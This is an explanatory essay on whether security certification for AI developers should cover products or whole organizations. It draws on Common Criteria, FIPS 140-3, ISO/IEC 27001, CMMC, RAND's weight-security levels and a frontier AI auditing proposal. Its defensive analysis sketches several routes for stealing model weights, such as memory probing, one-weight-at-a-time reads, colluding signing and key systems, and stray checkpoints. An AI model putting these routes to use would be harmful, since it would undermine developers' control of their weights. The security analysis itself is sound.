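# Certifying products versus certifying organizations in security assurance, and which suits AI developers

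## What security certificates cover: products, organizations and scope

A security certificate is a document in which an independent body states that something meets a published set of security requirements. Buyers and regulators ask for certificates because they can seldom inspect a supplier's security themselves. A bank can't take apart the firewall it buys, and a defense ministry can't inspect the network of a machine shop it sends drawings to, so each relies on a specialist who has done the inspection. This practice is called conformity assessment. Its official definition covers requirements on a product, a process, a system, a person or a body, according to the website of European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about another, because a firewall can pass every test while its maker leaves customer records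 on an open server, and a company with careful staff can still ship a bad firewall.

Every certificate has an object (the thing certified), criteria (the requirements it had to meet), an assessor (whoever checked it) and a scope (the stated boundary of what the assessor examined and the certificate covers). Scope is the easiest of these to overlook. A company with offices in ten countries can hold a genuine certificate for one data center, and its sales staff may then describe the whole company as certified. To prevent this, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), an international standard for bodies that certify products, requires them to bind their clients by contract to claims that fit the scope. It defines the scope of a product certificate as the identification of the product, the certification scheme used, and the standards the product meets, including their publication dates.

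Most security certificates cover either a product or an organization. In product certification, an independent party confirms that a specified version of a product meets stated security requirements. In organization certification, an independent party confirms that an organization, or a defined part of it, runs required security practices.

### The standards for certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check the certifiers. They check product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, the 2012 standard just described, which ISO/IEC confirmed in 2024 and has since marked for revision. Bodies that audit management systems are checked against ISO/IEC 17021-1, published as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015). A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run some part of its work.

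ISO/IEC 17065 uses "product" broadly to include software, hardware, services and processed materials such as lubricant, and most of its rules apply equally to processes. Some product certification schemes only test a single specimen. Others also assess the supplier's quality management and take samples from the production line and from shops. A product certifier may therefore spend days studying how a factory runs, but the certificate still applies to the factory's products, not to the factory.

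Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management-system certificate shows that an organization's system conforms to the relevant standard, that the organization has put it into effect, and that the system can consistently achieve the organization's own policy and objectives. Because the organization sets those objectives, it can make the last claim easier to meet by choosing modest ones. ISO/IEC also notes that every audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee complete conformity, and it makes the certified organization, not the certifier, responsible for staying in conformity.

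Accreditors distinguish between certifying a product and certifying the management system of the company that makes it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a company from putting its management-system certification mark on a product. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) addresses whether a written statement may appear on packaging that touches food, such as a tomato can or a milk bottle. It allows the statement, provided that it refers to the management system and not to the food, but does not allow the mark. By the same logic, a software company with a certified security management system should not call its software certified.

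Much of both standards concerns impartiality, because the applicant pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls this payment a potential threat to impartiality and requires certifiers to document how they deal with such threats. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids a product certifier from designing, making, installing or maintaining the product it certifies, and from selling advice to the client.

### Four schemes

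The Common Criteria are an international set of rules for evaluating the security of information technology products such as smart cards, operating systems and firewalls. The developer first defines the Target of Evaluation (TOE), the exact product or part of a product that the evaluators will examine. The TOE can be narrower than what the customer buys, such as a single configuration with the remote-management features switched off. The developer then writes a Security Target, which states the TOE's boundary, its security claims and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy or that the device is in a locked room. A licensed laboratory evaluates the TOE, and a certification body issues the certificate. For the laboratories, a European specification, CEN/CLC (2024), adapts ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Certification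 bodies can hold accreditation under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, as one private certifier does according to its entry in the Swedish register (Swedac, *atsec information security AB*). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 1,864 certificates from European laboratories by November 2017, with about 150 more added each year.

Common Criteria certificates often carry an Evaluation Assurance Level, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, from basic functional testing at EAL 1 to mathematical verification of the design at EAL 7. It does not measure how much the product protects against, so a product can have a high level even if its Security Target claims little. Countries recognize each other's certificates only within limits. The agreement in force since 2014 covers evaluations up to EAL 2 and those based on a collaborative Protection Profile,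 a shared set of requirements for one type of product, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's federal information security office.

FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary, such as a chip, a plug-in card or a software library. The vendor draws the boundary, within the standard's rules, and chooses which of four security levels to aim for. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and very little physical protection. At Level 2, the module must show signs of tampering, and operators must prove their role. Level 3 requires stronger resistance to physical intrusion and checks on each operator's identity. Level 4 requires the module to detect and respond to intrusion from any direction and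 to withstand abnormal temperature and voltage. Accredited laboratories run the tests, and a joint program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews their reports and issues the certificate. The certificate does not cover anything outside the boundary, including the application that calls the module, the people who run it, and what happens to data after the module decrypts it.

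ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for certifying an organization's security. It covers the information security management system (ISMS), which is the set of policies, risk assessments and controls an organization uses to manage information security. The organization decides whether the ISMS covers the whole company, one subsidiary or one online service. It then assesses its own risks, selects controls to treat them, and compares its selection with a reference list of 93 controls in the 2022 edition. It records which controls it has adopted or excluded, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability. Auditors from an accredited certification body read the documents, interview staff and sample the records. The standard mostly prescribes how to decide about controls and seldom how strong each one must be, so two companies with the same certificate can have quite different defenses. A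 customer who wants to know which controls a supplier has adopted has to ask for the Statement of Applicability.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's program for its contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out three levels. Level 1 has 15 requirements and protects federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government and a contractor exchange under a contract. Contractors assess themselves at this level. Level 2 has 110 requirements, the same ones as in NIST SP 800-171, and protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but unclassified government information. Depending on the contract, the contractor either assesses itself or hires an authorized outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to defend against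 more capable attackers, and government assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency check compliance. A contractor that misses some of the lower-weighted requirements at Level 2 or 3 can get a conditional status if it scores at least 80 percent and closes the gaps within 180 days.

CMMC does not fit neatly among organization certificates. The Code of Federal Regulations attaches CMMC status to an information system, and a company can have several such systems, though people speak of a CMMC-certified company. The contractor must specify the scope before the assessment begins, and the rules categorize its equipment by what the equipment does with CUI. Many contractors confine CUI to an enclave, a separated part of their systems, to keep the assessment small; the regulation gives the example of a stricter Level 3 enclave inside a Level 2 one. CMMC's private assessors must meet ISO/IEC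 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, rather than either of the two accreditation standards described above.

Two further schemes fall between product and organization certification because each covers a service or system in operation. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing cloud services against common federal security requirements, so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. Under CMMC, a contractor may keep CUI with a cloud provider only if the provider's offering meets FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent.

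| Scheme | Object certified | Who sets the scope | What the assessor does | What the certificate names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A specified version of a product, or part of one (the TOE) | The developer, in the Security Target, sometimes following a Protection Profile | A licensed laboratory examines documents and tests the TOE; a certification body reviews the work | Product and version, with the assurance level or Protection Profile |
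| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | The vendor, within the standard's rules for the module boundary | An accredited laboratory tests the module; US and Canadian authorities review the report | Module, versions, security level and the configurations tested |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organization's ISMS | The organization | Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records | Organization, sites, a short description of the scope, and the version of the Statement of Applicability |
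| CMMC (Levels 2 and 3) | The information systems that hold or protect CUI | The contractor, following rules about where CUI goes | Assessors check each requirement against evidence from the systems in scope | Company, supplier codes linked to the systems, level and date |

In all four schemes the applicant draws the boundary, but some schemes give it more freedom than others. An ISO/IEC 27001 applicant has the most, since the standard requires it to consider its circumstances and its dependence on outsiders but does not prescribe where the boundary goes. A FIPS 140-3 applicant can choose a small module but cannot leave out components on which the module's security depends. Under CMMC, scope depends, at least in principle, on the information involved, so a server that stores CUI is in scope even if the contractor would prefer to exclude it.

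The right-hand column matters as much for an outsider. A Common Criteria certificate refers the reader to a Security Target, which is normally public. A CMMC Level 2 certificate must give the company's name, the assessor's name, a reference number, the date, the level, and the codes the government uses to identify suppliers. It need not describe the systems it covers. That description is in the contractor's system security plan, and the government's assessment database records the plan's name, date and version. The Department of Defense can use those details to trace the plan, but a member of the public who sees the certificate cannot tell whether it covers a company's entire network or forty laptops in a locked room.

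### Why one stolen copy of the weights is enough

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training them is expensive. RAND (2024), a study by the US research organization of how to protect weights from theft, cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To reproduce such weights independently, a rival would need the computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how used to create them. According to RAND, a thief needs only to know the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and to have enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time.

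A stolen copy of a model also works as well as the original. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The developer can't recall the copy either. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and its references point to models from Meta and Mistral. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, there is no point in guarding particular copies.

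A model's weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. One of the 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND catalogued is to find an additional, less secure copy, and RAND warned that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Engineers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, during and after training, and every group of machines that serves a finished model to users needs its own copy. From its second level of protection upward, RAND therefore recommends monitoring copies across the organization's network and gathering them onto a limited number of controlled systems. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

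### Security levels and environments

RAND grades protection by the attackers it should stop. Its security levels (SL1 to SL5) are:

- **SL1:** likely to stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who fire off untargeted attacks at everyone.
- **SL2:** likely to stop most professional attackers who are looking for easy opportunities and put only moderate effort into any one target.
- **SL3:** likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
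- **SL4:** likely to stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of these a year.
- **SL5:** can plausibly claim to stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND deliberately chose fixed levels. It observed that general security frameworks had moved toward letting each organization define its own requirements, which can produce very different ideas of good security. That may be fine when a company risks only its own money, but it is harder to accept when a theft could hurt many other people. RAND therefore placed its levels closer to prescriptive standards such as FIPS 140-3.

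RAND also listed the minimum measures it would expect at each level, including some from existing schemes. The SL3 list includes SP 800-171, whose requirements make up CMMC Level 2, and will in future include CMMC Level 3. The SL4 list includes the High baseline of FedRAMP, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret government material. Each of these is one entry in a long list. A CMMC certificate would be only part of the evidence for SL3, which also requires measures such as an insider-threat program and software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. RAND called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority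 state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A security level describes how strong protection should be. It leaves open where the protection has to apply, and for this RAND considered five environments:

- model training;
- the research environment, where staff work with large trained models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on new data);
- internal deployment, for the developer's own use;
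- public API deployment, in which outside customers send requests to the model over the internet and sometimes fine-tune it;
- on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently.

The settings in which an AI developer's model weights are used differ in ways that matter to a certifier. Machines that serve the public have to stay online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. Researchers want flexible access to the weights, which makes the weights easy to copy. With on-premises deployment, the weights sit in another organization's building, under the care of staff the developer does not employ.

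A certificate meant to give outsiders reliable evidence that nobody can steal an AI developer's model weights could cover products, the organization, or everything that handles or protects the weights. Product certification would test the servers, encryption modules and serving software that handle the weights, each in a specified version against stated attacks. Organizational certification would assess the developer itself, on the ground that thefts often exploit people and procedures that no product test examines. An asset-based scope would cover whatever stores, processes, transmits or protects a named asset. CMMC applies this rule to controlled unclassified information (CUI), and a scheme for AI developers would apply it to the weights, wherever they are and whoever owns the machine.

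## The case for certifying products

A specified version of a product stays the same for as long as a laboratory needs to study it, whereas an organization's security changes from week to week as staff join, servers move and engineers grant each other access. The laboratory can therefore attack the product and see whether it breaks, and a buyer learns more from the result than from the maker's security policy. A second laboratory can obtain the same version, configure it in the same way and repeat the attack. Buyers can also compare several products of one type if they all have to meet the same requirements, and the Common Criteria expressly provide for this use of evaluation results.

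The argument applies well to model weights. To steal them, an attacker has to get them off a machine that holds them. Whether the attacker can do that depends heavily on the machine's hardware and software, and a laboratory can test both.

### From Security Target to certificate

The governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands developed the Common Criteria in 1994 by merging American, Canadian and European security standards (Sun, Li et al., *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, 2022). Vendors then no longer had to repeat much the same evaluation for each market.

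An evaluation begins with the Security Target. Besides the boundary and the assumptions, it lists the threats to the assets and any policies the product has to enforce. The developer then divides the solution between the product and its environment. Sun and colleagues explain that the developer has to show that the two parts together solve the whole problem. The product's share becomes a list of requirements from a standard catalogue, which has eleven classes covering areas such as audit logs, cryptography and user authentication. The evaluators assess the Security Target before the product because they will judge the product against it.

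The developer then supplies design evidence, which includes a specification of the product's interfaces, a description of its internal design, and an explanation of why attackers cannot bypass its security functions. The developer must also supply source code at higher assurance levels and a mathematical model at the highest. The evaluators look for errors and for places that seem fragile. For example, an unusually complicated interface counts as an "area of concern" even if nobody has found a flaw in it. The evaluators also read the manuals to see whether an administrator who follows them could leave the product insecure without noticing.

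Functional tests then check that the product behaves as specified. The developer runs tests and gives the results to the evaluators, who judge how much of the product those tests cover and run tests of their own.

In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators act as attackers. They confirm that the test machine matches the configuration in the Security Target, search for possible weaknesses, and write and run a penetration test for each plausible one. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' handbook, requires them to record the equipment, starting conditions, steps and expected results in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test and get an equivalent result. It also defines ordinary verbs, so that to "check" something takes no expertise but to "examine" it does. These rules make the tests repeatable, but not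 the search for weaknesses. According to the handbook, evaluators notice some flaws through personal experience, in a way that nobody can reproduce, so a second laboratory may well think of different attacks.

The laboratory puts its findings in a technical report. If the certification body confirms a pass, the product receives a certificate and appears on a public list.

### How evaluators grade attacks

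Almost any product breaks under enough effort, so evaluators need a rule for how much effort is enough. The rule is in the part of the Common Criteria called AVA_VAN, short for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis, which has five levels. For each attack that works, the evaluators add up points for what the attacker needed:

- time, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months;
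- expertise, up to 8 points for experts in several fields;
- inside knowledge of the product, up to 11 points;
- access to the product, up to 10 points;
- equipment, up to 9 points.

A single successful attack with too low a total fails the product.

| Level | How the evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | Fails if an attack succeeds with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Search of public sources | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
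| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources, plus an unstructured search of design documents and manuals | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.3 | A search focused on concerns from earlier steps, with academic research among the sources | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical search of all the design evidence, planned in advance | Moderate | 19 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same methodical search | High | 24 points or fewer |

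Suppose evaluators extract weights from a server by probing its memory. The attack takes three weeks (4 points), with access to the machine throughout (4). It also takes an expert (6), documents the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), and specialized equipment obtainable without undue effort (4). The total is 21, so the server passes AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5. If the maker seeks only AVA_VAN.4, the laboratory reports the attack as a residual vulnerability, and the server can get its certificate without a fix.

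The point values are a convention. The Common Criteria acknowledge that nobody has proved them mathematically, and that several weaknesses which each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination. The scale also does not reach the most capable attackers in RAND's security levels. A team of experts in several fields (8) that works for more than six months (19) scores 27 without counting its equipment, and a product that only such a team can break still passes AVA_VAN.5, the top grade. Leading intelligence agencies can field such teams, so passing would not show that a system meets SL5.

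### A Security Target for a weight-serving system

A target of evaluation (TOE) can be larger than a single device. The examples in the Common Criteria range from a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them, to an entire local network with its servers and software. An AI developer could therefore submit a complete weight-serving system for certification. In such a system, encrypted storage holds the weights and a key manager holds the keys that decrypt them. An inference server loads the weights onto accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, and answers requests through a narrow interface.

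The main asset is the weights in readable form. The decryption keys are also an asset, since they turn an encrypted copy into a readable one. So is the integrity of the server's software, because altered software could send the weights out. To protect the keys, the design uses remote attestation, a cryptographic proof, sent by a machine, of which software and configuration it is running. The threats and functions might then look like this:

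| Threat | Security function | What a laboratory could try |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends crafted requests to run code on the server or read its memory | The server accepts only text and returns only text | Send malformed requests; hunt for undocumented interfaces |
| A thief takes a disk or a backup | Storage holds the weights only in encrypted form | Search disks, temporary files and crash records for readable weights |
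| An operator tries to export the weights | No command returns weights, and total output has a hard limit | Log in as an operator and try to exceed the limit |
| An attacker installs altered software | The key manager gives keys only to a server that passes remote attestation | Start altered software and request a key |
| Someone beside the machine probes its memory | The hardware shields the weights while the model runs | Probe the memory and the links between chips |

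The Security Target would also state the assumptions that the key manager's administrators are competent and honest, that the servers are in a guarded building, and that the weights were safe until they reached the system. The training cluster and the researchers' machines, including any checkpoints on them, are outside the boundary.

RAND's advice for SL3 suits this kind of evaluation. Code that touches the weights should be minimal, offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, so that evaluators have less to read and attackers have fewer ways in. For serving customers, RAND suggests an interface that takes in text and returns only tokens or the model's scores for them. Small additions can defeat such an interface. An engineer who can read one weight at a time, perhaps for debugging, can collect them all by repeating the request. A function that runs the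 model with any loss function (a formula for scoring the model's errors) the engineer chooses is just as dangerous. Evaluators can check each function for this kind of leak if the version is fixed and the list of functions is short.

A laboratory could also measure the output limits that RAND proposes. One SL3 example, for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, allows 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is a tiny fraction of a leading model's weights. For SL4, RAND wants hardware to cap everything that leaves the protected system, at perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. A one-terabyte model could then output 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes per token, far less than a busy commercial service produces. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether legitimate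 users could tolerate them. A laboratory can verify that a limit holds, but not that it is low enough to protect the weights or high enough to run a business.

To compare serving systems from different AI developers, buyers would need a shared Protection Profile. Without one, each developer would choose its own threats and assumptions. Sun and colleagues worked on a profile for key-management appliances, which is a precedent for the key manager, but the inference server may be harder. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), a survey by Sun, Li and colleagues, nearly half of those who answered the question agreed that the lack of an approved profile makes certification difficult. One respondent complained that the Common Criteria had no method for products that rely on the cloud for some security functions. A developer would face that problem if it rented accelerators and relied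 on the cloud provider to keep other tenants out.

### Confidential computing as a certifiable product

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing addresses this gap by running the code inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, and RAND made it part of SL4, under several conditions. The hardware has to resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the protected environment and stay there. The environment may run only audited and signed code that was specified in advance, and that code may output only the model's responses.

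Each condition could become a requirement in a Security Target. The condition on keys would also change the design sketched above. A separate key manager that sends keys to servers does not meet that condition, so the key manager would have to move inside the protected hardware.

The accelerators determine how much of this a developer can claim. In mid-2024 RAND judged that confidential computing on these chips was not ready for production and that existing versions had no protection against physical attacks. Chipmakers have since released newer accelerators, so a laboratory would have to test the exact chip and firmware instead of relying on that judgment. A developer whose chip lacks physical protection could still claim to keep out a cloud provider's software and remote administrators, but it would have to drop the last row of the table and assume that guards keep attackers away from the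 machine.

The proposal that most favors product certification is one of RAND's suggestions for SL5, a device like an HSM that holds the weights as well as the keys. The device would run and fine-tune the model internally and have no function for releasing the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other approaches because nobody, alone or in a group, could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and it did not resolve how the devices would share weights across many accelerators during training. If someone builds one, a laboratory could test a sample, and the result would apply to identical units in any data center.

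FIPS 140-3 certification could add assurance about the module that holds the keys. RAND asks for a FIPS 140-3 enclosure at SL5, though it specifies "Security Level 6", apparently by mistake, since the standard has only four levels. RAND also warns that conforming to the standard may not be enough. The certificate covers only the module. If the module releases a key to a server and the server decrypts the weights, an attacker who can read the server's memory can copy the weights without touching the module.

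### Assumed administrators and assumed buildings

Critics of product certification object that the result holds only under the Security Target's assumptions about administrators and buildings. For example, if the Security Target assumes that only authorized users have physical access to the machine, the Common Criteria allow evaluators to set aside a weakness that an attacker could exploit only by handling the machine. The evaluators do not visit the customer's building to check whether access is restricted.

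For model weights, these assumptions leave out some of the most likely thieves. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, and a serving system's administrators are often employees. The AVA_VAN points also make a product look stronger against insiders than it is, because inside knowledge and access count as obstacles. In the memory-probing example, these accounted for 7 of the 21 points. For an engineer who already has the documents and works beside the machine, the attack rates only 14 points, which is low enough for the product to fail AVA_VAN.4.

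A developer can answer part of the objection by building more safeguards into the product. For SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. If the key manager enforces a similar rule for changes to its own settings, the Security Target can replace the assumption that every administrator is honest with the weaker assumption that no two of them will conspire. A laboratory can test whether one administrator can get around the rule. Buyers could demand this through a Protection Profile that rules out weaker designs. They would still have to trust the people who install the machines and guard the room.

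Defenders of product certification can also reply that Common Criteria evaluators do inspect people and buildings. Under the life-cycle requirements (class ALC), they examine how the developer protects the product's design and code during development, including door controls, visitor rules, checks on new staff, and whether people lose access when they leave the team. Evaluators can visit a site to watch the procedures in use and interview staff, and they should consult the certification body before deciding to skip the visit. Under a stricter version of the requirement, ALC_DVS.2, the developer must justify its measures against the strength of attacker the product is meant to resist, for every site and role up to delivery. Other ALC requirements cover delivery itself, where evaluators may inspect tamper-proof seals or ask customers how the product arrived. Some certification bodies, including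 Germany's BSI, also certify development and production sites separately, so that evaluators of several products can reuse one inspection.

This reply works for the sites where the maker develops and produces the product. For the weight-serving system, those are the offices where engineers write the server's code and the factories that build its hardware. The reply does not work for the data center where the system runs, which is part of the operational environment. An AI company that writes its own serving software is both maker and customer, so inspectors might visit the same offices from which researchers access the weights. But they would be checking whether someone could tamper with the serving software or steal its design, and a researcher's private copy of a checkpoint would not affect that.

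An AI developer could declare the weights part of the TOE. Training would then count as development under class ALC, and evaluators would have reason to examine the training cluster, the staff who can reach it and the transfer of weights between sites. This would be a real gain, but ALC requires confidentiality only as far as the product's secure operation depends on it, and a serving system can keep working securely after a thief has copied its weights. The developer would therefore have to write the secrecy of the weights into the Security Target. Each new checkpoint would also be a new version of the product and might need re-evaluation. Once the finished weights reach the data center that serves customers, ALC no longer applies, and the evaluators again have to assume that the guards and administrators there are reliable.

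## The case for certifying organizations

Auditors of an organization can check the guards and administrators whom product evaluators have to take on trust. This matters because model weights may well leak through people, permissions, suppliers and forgotten machines rather than through a flaw in a well-built server. A researcher who moves to another team may keep access to the old team's checkpoints. A contractor may store the password for the training cluster on a personal laptop. An engineer may copy a checkpoint to a spare server for a weekend's experiment and never delete it, leaving it on a machine that nobody remembers to update. A thief could use any of these openings even if the developer's serving system had passed AVA_VAN.5, the hardest of the Common Criteria attack tests.

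A wider product boundary would not help much, because a developer can't include a server in its Security Target if it has forgotten the server exists. Finding such a server requires asking how the company tracks its equipment, who may copy weights, and what happens to people's access when they change jobs. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors routinely ask such questions. Of the 93 controls on the standard's reference list, 37 are organizational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. The controls include background checks on staff, an inventory of information and equipment, reviews of access rights, and security terms in contracts with suppliers.

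### An ISO/IEC 27001 certification, step by step

Suppose an AI developer applies for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It has two offices, trains its models in a rented data center and serves them through a cloud provider.

The developer first writes down the scope of its information security management system (ISMS). The standard requires it to consider its legal and contractual duties, the expectations of customers and others, and the points where its work depends on outside companies. Within those limits, the scope can be "the development and operation of AI models" at all its sites, or only the service it sells to customers. If it chooses the service, the auditors will have no reason to look at the researchers' machines. The cloud provider's staff are outside the scope in either case, but the developer still has to manage its dependence on them, for example through the contract.

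To assess its risks, the developer first decides how it will measure them and how much risk it will accept. It then lists how information in scope could leak, change without authorization or become unavailable, and names an owner for each risk. The standard does not prescribe a scale, but many companies score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A researcher copying a checkpoint to an unmanaged machine might score 4 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, for a risk score of 20. If the developer has decided to act on anything above 10, it has to treat this risk. It can add controls, give up the activity, pass part of the loss to an insurer, or have the risk's owner formally accept it.

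The developer compares its chosen controls with the reference list to make sure it has not overlooked one it needs, and records the result in the Statement of Applicability. For the checkpoint risk, it might adopt quarterly access reviews and software that blocks large transfers. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Before the certifier arrives, the developer also has to audit itself and have its senior managers review the results.

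ISO/IEC 17021-1, the accreditation standard for these certifiers, divides the audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, check site conditions and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They also point out weaknesses that could cause trouble later. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the system is working. For example, an auditor might take the list of 300 people who can read the checkpoint store, pick 20 names and compare them with the personnel records. The auditor might find that one of the 20 has moved to the sales team but can still download every checkpoint.

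The auditor records this as a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the company's own system. It is minor if it looks like an isolated lapse, and major if it casts serious doubt on whether the system can work as intended. The developer has to remove the access, find out why it persisted (perhaps the personnel department never tells the administrators about internal moves) and check for similar cases. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept a plan for fixing it. For a major one, the certifier has to verify the fix before issuing a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. People who did not carry out the audit must make the final decision. The certificate then lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

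This audit found a weakness that no product laboratory would have looked for, but it did so partly by luck. If six of the 300 people have access they should have lost, an auditor who picks 20 names at random has about a two-in-three chance of missing all six, and a thief needs only one of those accounts. The duty to check for similar cases helps only after the auditor has found the first one.

### Brundage and colleagues on auditing the whole company

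The most detailed argument for examining AI developers as organizations comes from outside the ISO tradition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information should check the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. The risks it covers include theft of weights, misuse of AI systems, unintended behavior by them, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The audits would reach conclusions with a stated level of confidence, which is looser than a pass-or-fail certificate. The proposal is still relevant to certification because it argues that the company as a whole is the most important level of analysis.

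Brundage and colleagues base this on what they call abstraction errors. An auditor makes an abstraction error by examining a part, or a simplified version, of something and treating the result as enough to judge the whole. The finding about the part can still be correct. They describe four ways this can happen. One of them, configuration drift, concerns changes to a system after the audit. The other three would arise even if the system never changed.

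**Portfolio blindness** comes from auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI developers keep many models, including research versions, partner previews, customer-specific variants, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might confirm that a developer guards its flagship model well, even though a partner's preview of the more capable next model sits on a less secure system. A reader who assumes the audit represents the whole company would then overestimate its security.

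**Non-compositional security** means that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. Brundage and colleagues mostly illustrate this with model behavior: a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together. The same problem can arise in protecting model weights. Suppose that a key manager releases keys only to software with the company's digital signature, and that a separate build system signs any code that one senior engineer has approved. Each might pass its own evaluation, but together they let that engineer approve a program that requests the keys and copies the weights.

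**Boundary mismatch** occurs when a company protects one boundary well and another badly. A developer may run a public service with strict logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training machines and stored weights less protected. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have lost research-related intellectual property to theft, and they suspect that many other cases never became public.

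Boundary mismatch is the most damaging of these errors for product certification, because it makes a strong certificate for the serving system nearly irrelevant to theft. But all of these errors are arguments against a narrow scope, and an organization certificate can be narrow too. ISO/IEC 27001 lets the applicant leave out its research department, and an auditor who examines only the rest makes the same mistake as one who examines only the flagship model. Even a certificate that covers the whole company can be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues' examples include custom weights that a developer has moved to a data center controlled by a customer, where the developer's internal procedures may do little to protect them.

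To understand the company as a whole, lead auditors would combine three perspectives. The first, models and systems, covers everything the company has built, including unreleased models and the security systems that protect them. The second, computing hardware, covers how much the company has, who can access it and what it is used for. A company that can't account for its chips may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. The third, governance, covers who makes decisions, who is responsible for what, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. Understanding governance also helps auditors judge the other evidence, since a document is less reliable if its author had a reason to make things look good.

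### Four levels of assurance

Nobody can examine all of this in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AALs measure how much confidence an audit supports, while RAND's security levels measure how strong the protection is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor. As the AAL rises, the audit widens from one system to the whole company, and the auditors take less on trust.

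| Level | Typical length | What the auditors examine | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | One AI system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | One or more systems, plus wider company practices | That the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
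| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision in the company | That their monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, including tampering with its hardware and with the monitoring itself | Little beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new tricks | Several million dollars a year |

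At AAL-1, auditors can test the system through the kind of interface customers use, read a limited set of internal documents, and interview key staff. At AAL-2, they also see records of past incidents and of how the company allocates its computing power, and they ask staff in several departments how decisions happen in practice. At AAL-3, they have the right to look at anything, monitor continuously, and directly verify every important part of the company's information security. AAL-4 is designed for a company that may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who report hidden computers or thefts.

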